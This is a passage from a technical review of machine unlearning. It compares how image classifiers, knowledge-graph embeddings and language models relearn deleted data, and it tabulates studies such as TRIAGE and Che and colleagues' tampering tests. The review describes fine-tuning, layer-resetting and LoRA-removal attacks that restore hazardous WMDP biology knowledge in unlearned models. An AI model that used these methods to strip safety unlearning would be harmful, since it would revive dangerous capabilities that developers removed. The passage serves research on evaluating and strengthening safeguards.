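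$$A_u(k)=80-70e^{-k/20},\qquad A_n(k)=80-55e^{-k/100}$$

| Score needed | Steps, unlearned | Steps, never-trained | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 6 | 4 | −50% |
| 40% | 12 | 32 | 63% |
| 60% | 26 | 102 | 75% |
| 76% | 58 | 263 | 78% |

At the lowest threshold, the unlearned model appears to learn more slowly than a model that never saw the data, but only because it starts from a lower score. Because the threshold affects the comparison, testers should report results for more than one. The learning rate affects the savings much less than it affects relearning time. Halving it doubles the steps for both models but leaves the savings almost unchanged.

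An early ratio of this kind is the Anamnesis Index, which researchers introduced for zero-shot unlearning, where the developer no longer has any of the training data. It is

$$\mathrm{AIN}=\frac{r(M_u)}{r(M_n)}$$

where $r(M)$ is the number of steps that model $M$ needs to come within a chosen margin of the original model's accuracy on the forget set. If the original model scored 80% and the margin is 5% of that, the last row of the table gives an index of 58/263, or 0.22. Savings are one minus the index. A value of 1 is the goal, a value near zero means that the unlearned model relearns suspiciously fast, and a value above 1 means that it learns more slowly than a model that never saw the data. A developer with no training data couldn't compute the index, because training the reference model requires the retain set. It is a measure for researchers who still have everything.

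An index above 1 can result from unlearning that damages the model and slows its learning, so it doesn't show that unlearning was especially thorough. In the version of the savings formula that allows for a change in learning speed, a learner who has kept nothing and now learns half as fast has savings of −100%. The same slowdown can also hide real savings.

### Forgotten airplanes

Siddiqui and colleagues ran the comparison in a setting where the reference model is easy to produce. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The forget set was 500 images, either all of airplanes or drawn from every class. To produce the reference model, they retrained from the same initial weights on only the other 49,500 images.

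The test is informative only if the network never trained on the forgotten images fails to classify them. That network can recognize a typical airplane it has never seen because it was trained on thousands of similar ones. Its accuracy was close to 100% on typical images and on a random selection (which is mostly typical), so relearning had almost nothing to restore. The researchers therefore concentrated on atypical images, which a network rarely classifies correctly unless it was trained on them. The never-trained network classified fewer than half of the atypical airplanes correctly.

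They then fine-tuned every network on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images, and tested it on other forgotten images. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised the accuracy of networks unlearned with SCRUB, random relabeling or circuit breaking (a relative of RMU) from around 50% to nearly 100%, but hardly changed the accuracy of the network never trained on the forget set. Adding forgotten airplanes to the relearn set slightly raised that network's accuracy on other atypical airplanes. This didn't happen when the forget set came from every class, presumably because training on one atypical image helps little in classifying another.

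This is some of the clearest evidence in the relearning literature. The relearn set contained none of the tested images, and the comparison with a model that never saw the data rules out further training on ordinary airplanes as a sufficient explanation. The main limitation is that remembering 500 specific pictures is much narrower than knowing about a subject.

Siddiqui and colleagues also replaced the retain set with images from the test set, which the networks had never seen. Recovery was weaker, though the difference shrank as they added forgotten images. Retained training images may work better because they pull the weights back towards values that fitted the original training set, including the images the networks were supposed to forget.

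Membership inference, a common privacy test, uses a network's loss on an image to predict whether that image was in the training data. A simple version was right 51.6% of the time for the SCRUB network and 52.2% for the network never trained on the forgotten images, where guessing would give 50%. The test therefore did not distinguish the two networks, even though the SCRUB network recovered nearly all of the forgotten images.

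### Distance from the original weights

To find out why some methods resisted relearning better than others, Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between each network's weights and those of the original. SCRUB, circuit breaking and random relabeling had barely moved the weights, and relearning undid them most easily. Methods that moved the weights further were generally more resistant.

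They also checked whether the two networks were linearly connected. If $\theta_0$ is the original network and $\theta_u$ the unlearned one, they measured accuracy along the line

$$\theta(m)=(1-m)\,\theta_0+m\,\theta_u$$

as $m$ goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy collapses somewhere along the way, a barrier separates the networks. There was a barrier between the original and the never-trained network, but none between the original and SCRUB's. Fine-tuning could presumably carry SCRUB's weights most of the way back without ever making the network worse.

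The researchers turned these observations into three unlearning methods:

- Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- Weight-distance regularization minimizes $L(D_r)-\mu\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$, where $\mu$ is a positive constant, so it rewards the network for moving away from the original while it keeps performing well on the retain set.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning raises the loss at the midpoint between the two networks, which creates a barrier.

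On CIFAR-10, weight distortion and weight-distance regularization resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. Connectivity-based fine-tuning did less well, although it created a larger barrier. It had moved the weights relatively little, and the researchers concluded that the distance the weights move predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than the size of the barrier does.

Weight distortion never trains on the forget set. Its success is consistent with the theorems on linear networks, which show that when weights greatly outnumber associations, relearning a set of associations repairs little of the damage from random noise.

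The table shows accuracy on atypical images from Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs. The last two columns give the results of fine-tuning on the retain set alone and on the retain set plus ten forgotten images.

| Network | Before relearning | Retain set | Retain set and 10 forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained | 67.5% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
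| Weight distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Weight-distance regularization | 84.4% | 73.9% | 75.8% |

Here the new methods beat SCRUB but after relearning stayed 10 to 17 points above the network that never saw the data. The figures in the first column are consistent with a test set of only 77 images, so a gap of a few points could come from two or three images.

The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. After one epoch of unlearning on CIFAR-10 and then relearning on the retain set, a network treated with weight distortion recognized 61.1% of the forgotten images and 90.1% of the test images. A network treated with ordinary fine-tuning and weight decay recognized 99.99% of the forgotten images and 93.7% of the test images. Extending that fine-tuning to 100 epochs lowered the share of forgotten images recognized after relearning to 66.1%, but it took about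 2.5 hours, compared with three hours to train the original network. TAR, a method built to resist tampering in language models, took about nine hours and added no resistance.

Weight distance itself may not be what protects a network. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing the outputs or making anything harder to relearn. Distance can predict resistance to relearning only if the unlearning method changes the weights in ways that matter for the forgotten images. Weight-distance regularization also became vulnerable when the researchers reused its settings on ResNet-34, which has almost twice as many weights, although they suspect the settings were a poor fit. Later work on language models, such as *Distance Is Not Enough*, directly challenges the link between weight distance and resistance to relearning.

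### When the reference improves too

In the image experiments, the network never trained on the removed data barely changed during relearning. Fazel and colleagues found a noticeable change in embeddings that were never trained on the removed data, so their leakage measure subtracts the increase seen in these reference embeddings.

They deleted a tenth of the training facts from two databases, FB15k-237 (drawn from Freebase) and CoDEx-L (drawn from Wikidata), and then trained on other true facts. For each method, they reported the most damaging of 48 training schedules, picked using a separate half of the test facts. The table gives leakage in mean reciprocal rank for three types of embedding. KAU is their own method.

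| Database and embedding | GraphDPO | ZeroFisher | KAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.022 |
| FB15k-237, TransH | 0.039 | 0.069 | 0.021 |
| FB15k-237, RotatE | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| CoDEx-L, TransE | 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.021 |
| CoDEx-L, TransH | 0.062 | 0.144 | 0.031 |
| CoDEx-L, RotatE | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.018 |

On FB15k-237 with TransE, the original model scored only about 0.058 higher on the deleted facts than the model never trained on them, so GraphDPO's leakage of 0.044 was 76% of what exact unlearning would have removed. Its leakage on CoDEx-L was slightly larger, but only 31% of the gap there.

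ZeroFisher's leakage in the first row is 129% of that gap. Part of the excess over 100% may come from how leakage is measured. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score to 0.05 while the never-trained model scores 0.09, and fine-tuning then raises both to 0.14. The unlearned model gains 0.09 and the never-trained model gains 0.05, so the leakage is 0.04 even though the two models end up equal. Unlearning that pushes the score below the reference therefore counts as leaky even if it leaves no extra knowledge. GraphDPO's result in the same row doesn't have this problem because its score had not fallen below the reference.

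KAU predicts how later training will move each deleted fact and applies the forgetting loss to the position after that move. In a simplified linear model, the share of an edit that survives later training is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\lambda+\sigma}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the edited direction affects the facts in the new training data, and $\sigma$ is smaller when that training lasts longer. If $\lambda$ is nine times $\sigma$, only 10% of the edit survives. KAU favors directions with a small $\lambda$, and removing the prediction step more than doubled its leakage.

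Fazel and colleagues also tested replacements for KAU's objective, using TransE on FB15k-237 and aiming for a similar amount of initial forgetting. Leakage was 0.0250 with plain forgetting, 0.0150 with the best alternative and 0.0111 with KAU. Weight-distance regularization reduced leakage somewhat. Weight distortion was the only alternative that didn't, so its success with image classifiers did not extend to this setting.

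### Language models trained on filtered text

When a language model learned facts in fine-tuning, researchers can train a reference model that never saw them. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), researchers made models unlearn a tenth of a dataset, then fine-tuned them on a random tenth of what they had unlearned. A reference model trained only on the retain set produced few of the forgotten answers at any point. Models unlearned using NPO with the paper's new update rule, which treats each weight matrix as a whole, stayed close to this reference throughout, while those unlearned using RMU with ordinary updates rebounded sharply. A short attack therefore doesn't always reveal a difference between a model that unlearned the data and one that never saw it.

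This comparison is much harder for knowledge learned in pretraining, because the reference model has to be pretrained without that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for the biology in WMDP in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on the full text and the others on filtered versions. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. To keep the amount of training equal, they trained the filtered models on the remaining text slightly more than once. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks.

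O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones that had undergone circuit breaking. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology test, so they changed the test to limit such shortcuts. In one version, they left out every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. In another, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

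Before any attack, circuit breaking looked slightly better on the multiple-choice version, and filtering looked slightly better with the options hidden. The filtered models then resisted fine-tuning on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the circuit-breaking models withstood. According to the researchers, attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps.

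They repeated the attack with WikiText, which has no particular connection to biology. The filtered models' scores didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Since the filtered models gained nothing from WikiText, it can't have supplied the answers, and the circuit-breaking models must still have had the knowledge. Dang and colleagues' WikiText attack restored nothing, but it was far smaller and WikiText had also been their retain set, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

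Two smaller-scale studies report token counts from which savings can be calculated. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, so the unlearned model's savings were 33%.

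In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the same target but applied RMU to a model whose training data they had already filtered, so the model had little medical knowledge for RMU to hide. The table gives the number of fine-tuning tokens each model needed.

| Model size (weights) | Filtered | Filtered, then RMU | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | −34% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | −43% |
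| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | −40% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | −47% |

RMU by itself evidently makes medical text harder to learn, even for a model with almost nothing to recover. The 33% savings in the earlier experiment may therefore understate how much knowledge RMU left in place, because the same effect would have slowed that model's learning too.

### How fast an untaught model learns

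The filtered model in the last row matched the unfiltered one after training on only about 100,000 tokens, roughly one for every 200,000 tokens in its pretraining. However, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted relearning from 3,000 times as much text.

The two results probably differ because they are based on different measures. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the words of medical papers. Much of that depends on vocabulary, phrasing and the standard layout of a paper, which a fluent model can pick up from a few dozen examples. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine mostly from educational web pages, so it had little advantage in the style of research papers. Answering factual questions requires particular facts, and a model has to learn each one separately. A reference model that catches up quickly on text prediction may therefore still do much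 worse on factual questions.

The comparison gets harder as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to catch up with an unfiltered model. When $T_n$ is very small, savings are hard to measure, just as Ebbinghaus's method fails with a list that a person can learn in one reading.

General ability can also raise a score when there is nothing correct to learn. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents with deliberately false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to acquire. In many cases, this training raised the models' scores on WMDP. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. In a relearning test without a reference model, the same increase would have looked like recovered knowledge.

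A never-trained model can also sound well informed. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* describes an invented TOFU author whose father was a radiologist. Asked which of the author's books most shows his father's influence, the original model names *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle*. The never-trained model names "The X-Ray of Shadows", a title it made up. The probability that the never-trained model assigns to the true answer varies widely between questions, because the retain set makes some answers easier to predict than others. No single score can therefore be the threshold for counting every fact as forgotten.

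### What the reference costs and how clean it is

Training a model without the data to be removed is exact unlearning, so a developer with the resources to train this reference model no longer needs the approximate method. The computing time required varies enormously. Fazel and colleagues retrained an embedding on CoDEx-L with TransE in four minutes. The attacks by O'Brien and colleagues processed 305 million tokens in about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At that speed, pretraining one of their models would take about 61,000 processor hours, or seven years on a single processor. Filtering the text added less than 1% to the computation.

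A filtered model may also still have learned some of what the filter was meant to exclude. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English web pages that quoted a few French sentences. Removing whole documents can't easily prevent this, because the passage to remove may be one line in an otherwise ordinary page.

Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered individual tokens, which kept much more medical knowledge out of the models than filtering whole documents did. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered model predicted it about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation.

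The savings depend on which reference model is used. The RMU model's savings were 33% relative to the document-filtered model, 67% relative to a model that could read medical tokens but never had to predict them, and 92% relative to a model trained with a placeholder in place of those tokens. A reference that still knows some medicine makes unlearning look more thorough than it was, but one trained on text full of gaps may learn slowly for reasons besides its lack of medical knowledge.

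*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compared how filtered and suppressed models relearn with how a third kind does, a fresh model trained to imitate the suppressed one's outputs. The fresh model starts from random weights, so it can inherit the suppressed model's behavior but not knowledge that never shows in its outputs. If it relearns more slowly than the suppressed model, that suggests something was hidden in the suppressed model's weights. This comparison doesn't save compute, because the imitation took as many training steps as the original pretraining.

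Developers could also plan for the comparison during pretraining. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers knowledge of a chosen subject into designated weights, even when some of the relevant text is mislabeled. In principle, a single training run could then produce both the original model and a stand-in for the never-trained one, made by removing those weights. The resulting model resisted fine-tuning, unlike models unlearned after pretraining, but the method uses computation less efficiently, and a developer would have to choose the subject before training began.

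## Standard unlearning methods tested side by side

Developers choosing an unlearning method need to know how well each one withstands relearning, but the usual benchmarks don't help much. *RepSelect* points out that neither TOFU nor MUSE (a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books) includes a relearning test. Researchers mostly design their own tests, so a difference between two papers' results may come from the tests rather than the methods. A few studies, however, have given several methods the same relearning treatment.

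### Twenty examples on TOFU

In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), Yin, Liu and colleagues compared 14 unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 1 billion weights. They took models that had unlearned a tenth of TOFU (400 question-answer pairs), fine-tuned each one on 20 of those pairs, and measured ROUGE-L on others. They ran the fine-tuning once with LoRA and once by changing all the weights. The table shows four of the methods. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. Utility is TOFU's combined score for what the model should still know, measured before relearning.

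| Method | Utility | ROUGE-L after LoRA relearning | ROUGE-L after full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.300 | 0.348 | 0.342 |
| Gradient difference | 0.470 | 0.429 | 0.408 |
| SimNPO | 0.594 | 0.458 | 0.450 |
| RMU | 0.571 | 0.471 | 0.398 |

NPO resisted relearning best in both tests, but it had also damaged the model most. Before relearning, NPO and RMU had removed the target knowledge about equally well, with averages of 0.296 and 0.279 over four forget-set scores. RMU's unlearning was easier to undo, but its model had kept almost twice as much utility as NPO's. The ranking of the other three methods depended on the attack, with RMU last of the four under LoRA and second when all the weights could change.

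It is hard to tell from the scores how much knowledge came back. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) report that a version of the same model that was never trained on the forget set scored 0.414 on ROUGE-L. They used a smaller forget set and may have calculated the score differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model with no knowledge of the forgotten authors may score at least as high as NPO's 0.348.

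SCRUB appears in fewer comparisons. Hu and colleagues included it in their WMDP test, where fine-tuning on background text restored the answers just as it did for GA, gradient difference and NPO. In the BLUR benchmark, fine-tuning on closely related text raised SCRUB's score on WMDP less than GA's or NPO's, but SCRUB had removed less knowledge to begin with. On Harry Potter, the same kind of fine-tuning raised SCRUB's score more than theirs.

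### Eleven unlearned models in TRIAGE

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning each one for five passes on 50 documents from the WMDP forget set. The original model scored 69.8% on the biology questions and 65.7% on general questions from MMLU. The table covers the eight versions that unlearning had changed noticeably. Adaptive RMU, a variant of RMU, adjusts the strength of the scrambling, and LoKU+FILA is designed for LoRA.

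| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | Average gain, biology and cybersecurity | General questions, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 27 points | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 30 points | 61.4% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 16 points | 62.9% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 17 points | 60.8% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 6 points | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 0 points | 26.8% |
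| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 0 points | 24.0% |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4% | 24.8% | 1 point | 25.3% |

After relearning, the first five models all ended up within about a point of the original biology score, so the test showed no real difference in how well the methods resist relearning. The gains differed because the models had forgotten different amounts. Adaptive RMU had the largest gain, 30 points, after losing 31, and DPO had the smallest, 6 points, after losing 5.

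The last three methods left models that answered general questions no better than chance. These models had probably lost the ability to answer questions of this kind at all, and fifty documents on hazardous subjects were too few to restore it. That is probably why the three methods seem to resist relearning completely. A developer who compared methods only by the gain from relearning would choose one of these three, even though the resulting model would be useless for other tasks.

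### A structural measure and its correlation with recovery

The researchers also looked for a sign inside the model that would predict recovery. Their measure, Concept Fisher or CoFi, records how sensitive the model's predictions on a collection of text $C$ are to each weight $\theta_i$. It averages the squared gradient of the loss $L$ over the texts:

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

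If unlearning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the CoFi shift is the relative change in the whole list of sensitivities:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C)=\frac{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)\rVert}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with sensitivities of 4 and 3, and unlearning reduces the second sensitivity to 2.5. The original sensitivities form a vector of length 5, and the change has length 0.5, so the shift is 10%.

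The researchers calculated the shift for the forget set, for material on neighboring subjects that the model should keep, and for ordinary Wikipedia text. RMU produced shifts of 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2%, so it affected the neighboring material almost as much as the forget set but had little effect on ordinary text. GA produced shifts of 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%, with the largest on ordinary text. A large shift on ordinary text therefore suggests that a model has collapsed, although its scores on general questions already show that.

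Across the 11 models, the shift on the forget set had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy that relearning restored (p = 0.03). The researchers conclude that the shift helps predict relearning in a way that accuracy after unlearning doesn't, but their results give reason to doubt this. Much of the correlation comes from three methods that had barely changed the model, so there was nothing to recover. Among the five methods that had unlearned something without collapsing the model, DPO had the largest shift and the smallest gain from relearning, and the rank correlation is about −0.3. For the same five, the accuracy lost in unlearning predicts the gain almost perfectly.

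Yin and colleagues found that a different measure was more strongly associated with recovery. They measured the log-probability margin between the correct token and the most likely alternative at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. The further this margin stayed above that of a never-trained model, the more ROUGE-L recovered, with rank correlations of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 for models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The margin stayed above the never-trained model's in 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size. The exception was gradient difference at the largest size, where the model had collapsed.

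The other models in TRIAGE show that neither the unlearning method nor the score after unlearning is enough to predict the effect of relearning. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba, 10 of the 12 methods left biology accuracy slightly above its original level. Relearning after RMU added only 0.1 points because RMU had removed nothing. On Zephyr-7B, GA and gradient difference had both reduced accuracy to chance on hazardous and general questions. The same relearning then restored 17 points after GA and almost none after gradient difference. A model whose accuracy has collapsed can therefore still contain knowledge that relearning restores.

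### Tampering with eight methods

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, made Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn the biology in WMDP with eight methods. To choose among eight checkpoints for each method, they used an unlearning score:

$$S=\frac{(W_0-W_u)-(G_0-G_u)}{W_0-W_{\text{chance}}}$$

$W$ is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and $G$ is general ability. The subscripts mark the original and unlearned models. Half of $G$ comes from MT-Bench, which grades long written answers, and the rest from two multiple-choice exams. A model that drops to chance on WMDP and keeps all of its general ability scores 1.

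The table shows five of the methods. ELM trains the model to respond as if it knew little about the subject, and TAR is built to resist tampering. The original model scored 70% on WMDP and 7.8 on MT-Bench.

| Method | Unlearning score | MT-Bench, out of 10 | WMDP, unlearned | WMDP, after the strongest tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 1.3 | 25% | 67% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 6.8 | 26% | 57% |
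| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 7.6 | 26% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 7.6 | 24% | 71% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 1.2 | 28% | 36% |

The last column gives the highest score from six kinds of tampering. These included pruning weights and altering activations as well as several kinds of fine-tuning, so the column doesn't measure relearning alone. Fine-tuning was especially effective, even though Che and colleagues limited it to 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

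TAR resisted relearning best by far, but its model had trouble producing fluent text, and Che and colleagues consider its robustness unremarkable for that reason. Gradient difference damaged fluency to a similar degree but gave no such protection. The gradient difference model still scored 52% on MMLU, well above chance, and regained 93% of its lost WMDP accuracy. In TRIAGE, gradient difference had pushed general accuracy down to 24%, and the model regained almost nothing. The same method can therefore look very fragile or very robust, depending partly on how badly it has damaged the model.

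Among the models that could still write fluently, the RMU model scored lowest after tampering. This advantage is modest, since the model regained 70% of the accuracy it had lost.

### RMU on two kinds of test

RMU's result also depends on the question format. Hu and colleagues ran their WMDP relearning test on a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with RMU, using both multiple-choice questions and written answers scored from 1 to 10.

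| Stage | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After relearning | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| After resetting the scrambled layer and relearning | 40.3% | 4.84 |

Ordinary relearning restored 83% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but only 9% of what was lost on written answers. Most of the written answers just repeated one token. Dang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that RMU's random target vector can cause this kind of incoherence.

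In the last row, Hu and colleagues set the weights of the scrambled layer to zero before relearning. The model then regained 73% of what it had lost on written answers, but less of the multiple-choice accuracy. The poor written answers after ordinary relearning were therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was gone, because an attacker who knew which layer to reset could get much better ones.

Multiple-choice and written tests can also give different results before any relearning. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one comparison, NPO and RMU reduced multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP to 28% and 27%. On written questions, 2% of answers contained the correct information after NPO and 16% after RMU, compared with 70% for the original model.

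NPO's low score partly reflects damage to the model. NPO had made all four answer letters similarly unlikely, and its model tended to produce malformed text, while RMU had mainly changed how its model ranked the options. In the comparison where the two models had nearly equal WMDP scores, the NPO model scored 46% on MMLU and the RMU model scored 60%. Fan and colleagues found that models unlearned with methods like NPO usually lost much more general ability on written tasks than on multiple-choice ones. A multiple-choice test of general ability can therefore miss some of the damage from deeper unlearning.

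### How hard the tester tries

Rankings also change with the amount of fine-tuning. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods reduced accuracy to below 40%, compared with 35% for guessing. One pass of relearning raised it above 45%, and five passes raised it to about 50%. If the cutoff were 48%, for example, these methods would count as robust after one pass but not after five.

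In tests by Łucki and colleagues, NPO resisted relearning better than RMU after five or ten examples, but the removed knowledge fully returned with both methods after 1,000. TRIAGE tested only one amount of fine-tuning and limits its claims to the ordering at that amount. It predicts that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, which could change the ordering.

How the developer changes the weights also affects how easily unlearning can be reversed. Hu and colleagues warn that LoRA makes reversal easier, and this applies most clearly when the LoRA correction is stored separately. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues describe separate storage as an advantage for developers, who can switch off the correction to get the original model back. Anyone who receives the correction as a separate file can do the same, without any relearning.

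It is less clear that an attacker benefits if the developer has merged the correction into the weights, because Hu and colleagues' attack on GA worked at least as well when unlearning had changed every weight. TRIAGE used LoRA on the same weight matrices for unlearning and relearning, which may have helped its attack.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

These results suggest a list of conditions that should be the same for every method in a comparison.

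| Hold fixed | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Original model and forget set | RMU seems resistant on Qwen3-32B, where it removed nothing |
| Accuracy on the forget set after unlearning | DPO has a small gain because it had forgotten little |
| General ability, including fluent writing | GA seems resistant because its model has collapsed |
| Which weights unlearning may change | LoRA can leave a removable correction on top of the original weights |
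| Relearn set, number of steps, learning rate and weights trained | RMU comes last of four under LoRA and second under full fine-tuning |
| Test questions and their format | RMU recovers on multiple choice but hardly on written answers |

None of these studies holds all the conditions fixed. The second and third are the hardest to meet because they result from unlearning and the tester can't set them directly. From the checkpoints that Che and colleagues saved, a tester could pick one per method with roughly the same WMDP accuracy and general ability, then attack only those. If a method has no such checkpoint, it can't remove that much knowledge without doing more damage to general ability, which is worth reporting.

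The tester also needs a measure that an attack doesn't distort. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) compares each candidate measure's scores before and after several attacks, across two models, three sizes of forget set and four unlearning methods.

### Which rankings repeat

The most consistent difference between methods is that NPO resists relearning better than RMU when the attacker fine-tunes on part of the forget set. Łucki and colleagues found this on WMDP with five examples, Yin and colleagues on TOFU with 20, and Fan and colleagues on WMDP with 100 steps. In all three studies, however, NPO had left the model with less general ability than RMU had. In TRIAGE, where the two models scored within two points of each other on general questions, both returned to 69.4% on biology after fine-tuning. This is consistent with the damage to general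 ability explaining NPO's usual advantage, but doesn't prove it, because NPO had removed much less knowledge than RMU in that test.

Brief fine-tuning restored most of the lost knowledge in models that stayed fluent and useful after unlearning. Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 points from every method that preserved general ability, and the five models in TRIAGE that did not collapse recovered almost everything.

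Gradient difference's ranking varies across tests. Fan and colleagues found it among the more resistant methods, and it ranked between NPO and RMU under LoRA fine-tuning on TOFU. Models unlearned with it regained nearly all the removed knowledge under the attacks of Che and colleagues, but none in TRIAGE. SCRUB's ranking relative to GA and NPO also changes with the benchmark.

Results also conflict on whether NPO or RMU holds up better when the attacker fine-tunes on unrelated text. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics and two language tasks, and found that RMU could hold up better than NPO in multiple-choice accuracy. In the earlier mathematics experiment on the same original model, NPO held up better.

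## Methods designed to resist relearning, and how long they hold

Standard unlearning methods are designed to change a model's answers, and brief fine-tuning often reverses that change. Since 2024, several groups have built methods intended to prevent this. Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set, while most of the others change the training objective, choose more carefully which weights to alter, or restart the model from partly random weights.

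A defense can slow relearning without removing any knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model relearns some facts in 40 fine-tuning steps, and a model never trained on those facts needs 400. A defense that makes the unlearned model ten times slower to train raises its figure to 400, so both models take equally long to learn the facts. But the facts are still in the unlearned model's weights, and an attacker who finds training settings that cancel the slowdown needs only 40 steps again. If the defense had removed the facts, the attacker would have to teach them from scratch, and better settings would help no more than they do with the model that never learned them.

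### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the attack part of the training. It borrows from meta-learning, which prepares a model for further training. Let $a(\theta)$ be the weights that result when a simulated attack $a$ fine-tunes a model with weights $\theta$. In outline, TAR minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[R(a(\theta))\right]+\lambda L(D_r)$$

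where $R$ is high if the attacked model has recovered the removed knowledge. The program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy, measures how much knowledge came back, and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy recovers less.

This takes a lot of computation, because each adjustment requires a short fine-tuning run. It also prepares the model only for attacks like the simulated ones. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA, was a weak point of TAR, probably because it changes the weights differently from the attacks used in training.

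In the comparison by Che and colleagues, TAR held up best against fine-tuning of up to 16 steps, but the model it produced could hardly write fluent text. TAR is now mainly of historical interest, since later methods resist relearning for longer and do much less damage to the model.

### Noise in the representations

RepNoise, also from 2024, tries to leave fine-tuning nothing useful to build on. RMU moves the activations for forget-set text towards one fixed vector, while RepNoise makes them resemble random noise. Its objective is roughly that of gradient difference with an extra term:

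$$L(D_r)-\beta L(D_f)+\alpha\,d\bigl(h_\theta(D_f),\text{noise}\bigr)$$

Here $d$ measures how much the distribution of the activations differs from that of random noise.

RepNoise failed in Deeb and Roger's test, but only after they searched at length for training settings that worked. The method may therefore deter someone who can make only a few attempts, but the number of training steps it survives under unsuitable settings is weak evidence of how much protection it gives.

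### Flat regions of the loss

In 2025, Fan, Jia and colleagues applied sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to unlearning. SAM looks for weights that keep a low loss even after a small change in any direction. If $L_u$ is the loss that an unlearning method minimizes on the forget set, SAM replaces it with

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq r} L_u(\theta+\delta)$$

which is the highest loss within a distance $r$ of the current weights. In practice, the program estimates the worst change $\delta$ with a single gradient step.

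The benefit of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) depends on the curvature of the loss around the unlearned model. Near a minimum with curvature $s$, moving the weights by a distance $m$ raises the loss by about $sm^2/2$. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 when the curvature is 100 but by only 0.02 when it is 4, so at lower curvature an attacker has to move the weights further to undo the unlearning. However, SAM protects only a small region, and long fine-tuning can move the weights outside it.

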